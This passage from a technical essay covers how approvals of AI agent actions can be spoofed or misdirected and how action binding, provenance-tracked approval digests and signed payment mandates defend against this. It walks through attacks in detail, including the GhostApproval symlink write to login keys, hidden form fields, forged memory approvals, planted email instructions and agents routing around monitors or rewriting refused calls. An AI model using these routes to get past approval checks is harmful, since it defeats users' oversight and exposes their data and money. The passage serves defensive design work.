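A user who loses her phone also loses her key, because the key can't be copied. Countersign doesn't yet have a recovery method, so she would need to enrol again. If the service allowed this with a code sent by email, an agent that reads her inbox could enrol its own device.

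Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company, give a useful test. A second component adds no real separation if the same party can change its rules, supply all its inputs, disable it or bypass it. An emailed recovery code fails this test if the agent can read the email. Registering a spare security key in advance is safer, but the user has to buy the key and keep it somewhere else. Synced passkeys avoid that expense but give weaker evidence of where the touch took place.

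The device must also suit the person using it. Someone who can't use their hands may be unable to touch a key but able to use a face scan. W3C allows presence tests other than touch, so a manufacturer could offer a different movement. For a blind user, Countersign may work better than a token with a small screen, because the phone's screen reader can read the request aloud. Other software can then read the text too, but Countersign doesn't depend on keeping it private.

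### Sixty approvals or three

Suppose the agent makes 60 requests in an eight-hour day. If each one must be approved on a separate device, the user has to pick up that device about every eight minutes. If only three high-risk requests need it, she picks it up about every two hours and 40 minutes. Five minutes a day for approvals would give her five seconds for each of the 60 requests, or 100 seconds for each of the three.

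The shorter list helps only if the service classifies a harmful request as high-risk. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and *r* the chance that the user then reads the prompt and refuses. The chance of stopping the request is *q* × *r*. The figures below are assumptions.

| Policy | *q* | *r* | Chance of stopping a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 requests need the device | 100% | 30% | 30% |
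| Three requests need the device | 80% | 90% | 72% |

With these values of *r*, the shorter list does better as long as it includes more than a third of the harmful requests.

The 90% has some support from Petracca and colleagues' laboratory study, in which unwarned EnTrust users refused 87% of the malicious requests they saw. But each user answered only a few prompts in one session. The 30% is a guess at how approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing without reading, would affect someone who answers 60 prompts a day. Breckenridge and colleagues did not study fatigue, and they say their definition doesn't cover users who approve requests without reading them.

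A company could measure *r* for its own staff by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that they ought to refuse. If they approve most of the tests, a stronger device won't help much, and the company would do better to shorten the list or block some actions. The three reserved requests might include sending files to a new address and making large payments. Adding another approval device should also be on the list, since an agent that can add one no longer needs the user's touch.

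## Approvals tied to one exact action

A user can press a real button on a trusted device and still authorise an action she didn't intend, if the prompt describes the wrong one. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes this failure in AI coding assistants.

The attack used a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file. Wiz prepared a project in which what looked like a settings file led to the list of keys that can log in to the user's computer. When the user asked the agent to set up the project, the agent followed the project's instructions and wrote an attacker's key to that list, which let the attacker log in. Three of the six assistants asked before writing, but their prompts showed only the name of the settings file, so the user made a real click without seeing which file the agent would change.

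| Assistant | When the user could object | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before the write, at a prompt with the harmless name | Anthropic rejected the report |
| Cursor | Before the write, at a prompt with the harmless name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Before the write, at a prompt with the harmless name | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | After the write, through an Undo button | Fixed in May |
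| Windsurf | After the write, through Accept and Reject buttons | Acknowledged the report; no fix by 8 July |
| Augment | Never, because no prompt appeared | Acknowledged the report; no fix by 8 July |

Anthropic replied in February that the attack fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. It argued that the user had confirmed she trusted the directory when she started the session, and had then approved the edit. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* summarizes this position as making the user responsible for the decision.

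This argument is partly right, because a malicious project that a user trusts can harm her in other ways, such as through a build script she runs herself, and a better prompt wouldn't prevent that. But she trusted one directory, and the write landed outside it. Claude had identified the file as a link in its reasoning, and the prompt could have warned her but didn't, so she can't reasonably be held responsible for a decision about a file that nobody showed her.

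In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. That doesn't explain why Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz says versions from 2.1.173 onward follow links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Google owns Wiz, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique*, so Wiz was testing its owner's product alongside competitors' products. It rated the flaw critical in both Google's product and Cursor.

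Approval prompts can also mislead users when no link is involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx altered approval prompts so that dangerous commands looked harmless. *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, by ahacker1, describes a flaw in which Copilot checked one file path for approval and then wrote to another.

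### How action binding works

Action binding ties an approval to one exact action, so that it can't authorise another. A monitor outside the agent's control would do this in seven steps:

1. It works out what the action will really do. For a file write, it follows any links to the final path.
2. It writes the operation, target and parameters in a fixed format, so that the same action always produces the same bytes. Call this description *a*.
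3. It shows the user the target and parameters from *a*, in a place where the agent can't change them.
4. It adds a single-use number *n* and an expiry time *t*, and computes the hash *h* = H(*a*, *n*, *t*).
5. If the user agrees, it stores the approval with *h*, again out of the agent's reach.
6. Just before execution, it works out the action afresh from the request that is about to run. This gives a new description *a*′ and a new hash *h*′ = H(*a*′, *n*, *t*).
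7. It runs the action only if *h*′ equals *h*, the time is before *t* and nobody has used *n*. It marks *n* as used before the action starts.

Suppose the agent asks to save a tax summary as summary.txt in the user's project, and she approves at 10:00:20. At 10:00:25, a malicious program replaces the file with a link to her list of login keys. The agent is ready to write at 10:00:31.

| | At approval | Just before the write |
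|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write |
| File name in the request | summary.txt | summary.txt |
| True target | summary.txt in her project | Her list of login keys |
| Hash of the new contents | C | C |
| Single-use number | 4817 | 4817 |
| Expiry time | 10:02:00 | 10:02:00 |
| Hash of the whole record | D1 | D2 |

The hashes differ, so the monitor refuses the write and cancels the approval. It can then show her a new prompt with the new target. If the monitor had hashed only the file name, both columns would have produced the same hash and the write would have gone ahead.

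A link swapped between the comparison and the write could still redirect the write to a different file. To prevent this, the monitor can open the file once, check which file it opened, and write through the same file handle.

In GhostApproval, the link was there from the start, so both columns would have contained the list of login keys and the hashes would have matched. Steps 1 and 3 would protect the user by showing her the true target, but only if she recognised the file and refused. The Copilot flaw is closer to the worked example, because the software used a different path from the one the user's approval covered.

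Binding also covers only what goes into the hash. A command such as `npm run build` runs whatever the project's files define, so its effect can change while its text stays the same. A monitor can detect changes to the script by including a hash of it in *a*, but that hash doesn't cover anything the script downloads as it runs, which is a good reason to keep a sandbox as well. Saved approvals, which VS Code offers for repeated commands, reduce the number of prompts but are no longer single-use.

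### What a web button will really do

The monitor can trace a file write's path to the file being written, but it can identify a click in a web page only by its position and a label that the page's author chooses.

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built an approval prompt for browser agents that takes its contents from the form the button submits. Before the agent submits anything, code outside the language model reads the form's destination and all its filled-in fields, including hidden ones. It picks out the recipient, the amount and any file to upload.

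In one example, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but clicking it submits hidden form fields that send 5,000 to a stranger. A prompt based on the label would mention only saving a draft, whereas the approval card shows a transfer, the stranger's address and the amount. The browser draws the card in its own interface, where page scripts can't restyle or cover it, and Deny is the default choice.

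The card also shows a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something. The code checks this by comparing the form with the words of her instruction. A first name isn't enough for a match, so if she asks the agent to email Sarah, an address that begins with "sarah" at an unknown domain still triggers the warning.

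When the agent submits the form, the software compares the outgoing request with what the user approved. Irshad and colleagues say this comparison covers the recipient and amount, and in one place they also include the type of action and the destination. They don't mention the uploaded file, although the card displays it. For the bank statements, the file matters as much as the address, so a defender who adopts the design should add the file to the comparison. Amounts also need care because the software ignores differences in format, and a rule that kept only the digits would treat 20.00 and 2000 as equal.

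#### The experiment

The researchers built 24 test scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks, and ran them on local web pages. A server recorded what each page received, so the results don't rely on the agent's own report. They tested five models in 293 runs, but about 85% of the runs used gpt-oss-120B or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
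|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The small difference between no prompt and an ordinary prompt follows partly from the design of the test. The test used a set of rules in place of a person, approving any prompt with a harmless label and refusing every card with a warning. The 0% therefore shows that the software put a warning on the attacks it had to catch, but not that people would heed the warning.

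With the card in place, the agent still reached the malicious step in 76% of the attack runs. Unwarned EnTrust users refused 87% of malicious requests. If real users refused at the same rate when the card warned them, a rough estimate is that 10% of attacks would succeed (0.76 × 0.13), which is still far better than 72%. But the card appears almost as often as an ordinary prompt, so it does little to reduce approval fatigue.

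In one scenario that tested binding directly, the page displayed the right payee until the user approved, then substituted the attacker's account as the form was submitted. The attack worked with no prompt and with the ordinary prompt, but the card's final comparison stopped it. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests of such pages to future work.

The form doesn't show who put the button on the page, and it may have been an advertiser's script. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) addresses this with INTACT, a system that records which party created or changed each element. INTACT shows the model one element at a time, allows only the actions that type of element can perform, and asks for the user's consent before acting on third-party content. On 1,091 copies of real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for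 a conventional planner. Even those attacks could at most trigger a consent request. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Its consent requests would still need to show the action's true effect, as the card does, so that the user can judge it.

### A claim of approval and a record of approval

Text that an agent reads can also contain a false approval. For example, its memory might contain a note that the user has agreed to all future refunds, and the model may treat it as real approval.

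*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that gives such text no authority. The gate sits in the harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls. It accepts permission only from the operator's settings and from approval events from the host program that displays the prompt. Each approval applies to one session and to a hash of the tool's name and exact arguments, so the agent needs a new approval if it changes the recipient.

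By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, which is looser than a single-use approval. The system partly makes up for this by keeping a separate record of recent actions and requesting another approval when the agent repeats an action that crosses a protected boundary, such as sending data out.

The researchers tried 12 business scenarios on one harness with three settings. When the operator had permitted 22 tools in advance, AGATE recorded 5 refusals for missing authority and 23 because of the data or file paths involved. With no tools permitted, it recorded 11 for missing authority and 8 because of data or file paths. One of those 11 refusals was of a refund request in the scenario with the forged note. One attack may lead to several refusals, so these figures don't measure how many attacks were prevented.

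They also show that the protection depends on how the operator sets permissions. If she permits the refund tool broadly, the agent can use it without approval, so the exact binding never applies. The checks on data must then catch the attack, and they can fail. In an earlier round, AGATE rejected a request to permanently delete a mailbox, the agent rewrote the parameters, and a later call reached the simulated deletion tool.

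AGATE also refused at least one step in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text from a file. These refusals came from the data checks, so they are not an argument against binding each approval to one action. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result, and they have not yet tested changed recipients or approvals that have already been used.

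AGATE can distinguish a sentence about an approval from an approval event, but it accepts the event as genuine. With some hosts, it infers the event, treating a request that needed approval as approved by the user if the request later runs successfully.

### A hash that includes what the agent has read

An exact approval can still cover a detail that came from an attacker. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, give the example of an email that suggests a daily health check and includes the attacker's web address. The agent stores the suggestion. Days later the user makes a genuine request for "that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address, which the user never chose.

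In a small trial, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the stored note, the request and a security warning from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. The model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 attempts.

Their defence tracks where each piece of the agent's information came from. If everything behind an action came from trusted sources, the action may run. Otherwise it needs the owner's approval of this digest:

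*δ* = H(*kind*, *causal*, *args*, *target*, *device*)

Here *kind* is the type of action, *args* its arguments, *target* its destination, and *device* the owner's device under whose authority the action runs. The unusual field is *causal*, a sorted list of everything that may have influenced the action, including web pages, emails, stored notes and the model's own text. The software computes the digest after filling in defaults and replacing aliases. The approval contains the digest, a single-use number, an expiry time and the identity of the person who gave it.

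Including the sources in the digest makes the approval very narrow. If the agent reads another web page after the user approves a job but before creating it, the list of sources grows and the digest no longer matches, even though the job is identical. This is safe, but it could produce many repeated prompts in a long session.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that, under seven assumptions, the gate runs an action only if all the action's sources are trusted or the owner has approved its exact digest. One assumption is that approvals arrive through a hardware-attested channel that the model can't write to. Most users don't have such a channel. Another is that every relevant read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints. Their code connects five of the ten and passes 42 tests, but they haven't measured the defence in a deployed agent. They also accept that a user may overlook a bad detail in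 a long description, which no digest can prevent.

### Signed payments

Payment systems already need this kind of approval because a bank may later have to show what the customer agreed to. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a draft browser standard, is designed to produce cryptographic evidence that a user confirmed the details of a transaction.

Secure Payment Confirmation builds on WebAuthn, the standard behind security keys. A bank that uses WebAuthn alone has to put the payment details into the challenge, which is meant to prevent reuse of old signatures. Each bank may then format the details differently, and the signature is no evidence that the browser displayed the amount. Secure Payment Confirmation gives the details their own fields and keeps the challenge for its original purpose. The interface in Chromium's *Secure Payment Confirmation* includes the payee's name and web address,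 and the card or account used to pay.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses the problem that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. It defines two signed authorisations that a merchant or payment company can check, a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. The shopping agent assembles both and obtains the signatures through a Trusted Surface, which displays the terms to the user. According to the payments company Eco, the Trusted Surface is the only role that the protocol forbids an AI agent to fill. Whichever party checks a mandate must use deterministic code to do so.

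The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which shops can use together with AP2, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the shop's full checkout terms and the shop's signature. The signature on the mandate therefore covers both, and neither the agent nor the shop can later change the price without invalidating a signature.

A closed mandate authorises a single finished checkout, while an open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent will make later, such as a pair of running shoes below a certain price. Eco explains in a separate guide that the user signs the open mandate, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the companies involved check the purchase against the user's limits. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

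Like a saved approval, an open mandate carries the risk that the agent will pick something the user wouldn't have chosen. But its records are more accurate than those of an extension that presses Allow. The user signs the limits and the agent signs the purchase, so an investigator can tell which of them chose the item.

### The right action and the wrong approver

Suppose a monitor with full action binding guards the bank statements. It identifies the file the agent is trying to send and the destination address, displays both, and computes the hash. A rogue extension then clicks Allow. The file and address haven't changed, the number is unused and the time hasn't expired, so every comparison succeeds and the monitor releases the file. Its record describes the upload accurately but wrongly attributes the approval to the user, who was away from the computer.

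A fresh number doesn't help here, because the monitor issues one for each prompt, whoever answers it.

| What goes wrong | What action binding does |
|---|---|
| Someone submits last week's approval again | Refuses, because the number is used and the time has passed |
| The target changes after approval | Refuses, because the hashes differ |
| The prompt would have displayed a misleading name | Displays the true target, but the user has to notice it |
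| The user approves without reading | Accepts |
| Software presses Allow | Accepts |

Browser makers rely on automatic approval when they test payments. A test in Mozilla's source code switches Secure Payment Confirmation to a mode that accepts automatically, so a test payment can contain all the right details without anyone having read them.

Binding an approval to one action identifies the action but not the person. A security key without a screen has the opposite weakness. The approval therefore has to come from somewhere that the agent and other software can't operate, such as a separate device that meets the I-HITL conditions.

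The agent must also have no way around the monitor. Wu and colleagues distinguish permission for an action from the power to make it happen, and point out that an unauthorised route may produce the same result. If the monitor checks the agent's upload tool but the agent can also send files from a terminal, the agent can send them without any approval, real or forged.

Unlike methods that examine the click, binding works the same way for a user who dictates her answer or presses a switch, because the hash doesn't depend on how she gave it. The monitor can separately store evidence about the approver, such as a device's signature, the client that sent the answer, or a label that the browser put on an agent's click. If the monitor has no such evidence, it should log the approver as unknown instead of entering the user's name by default.
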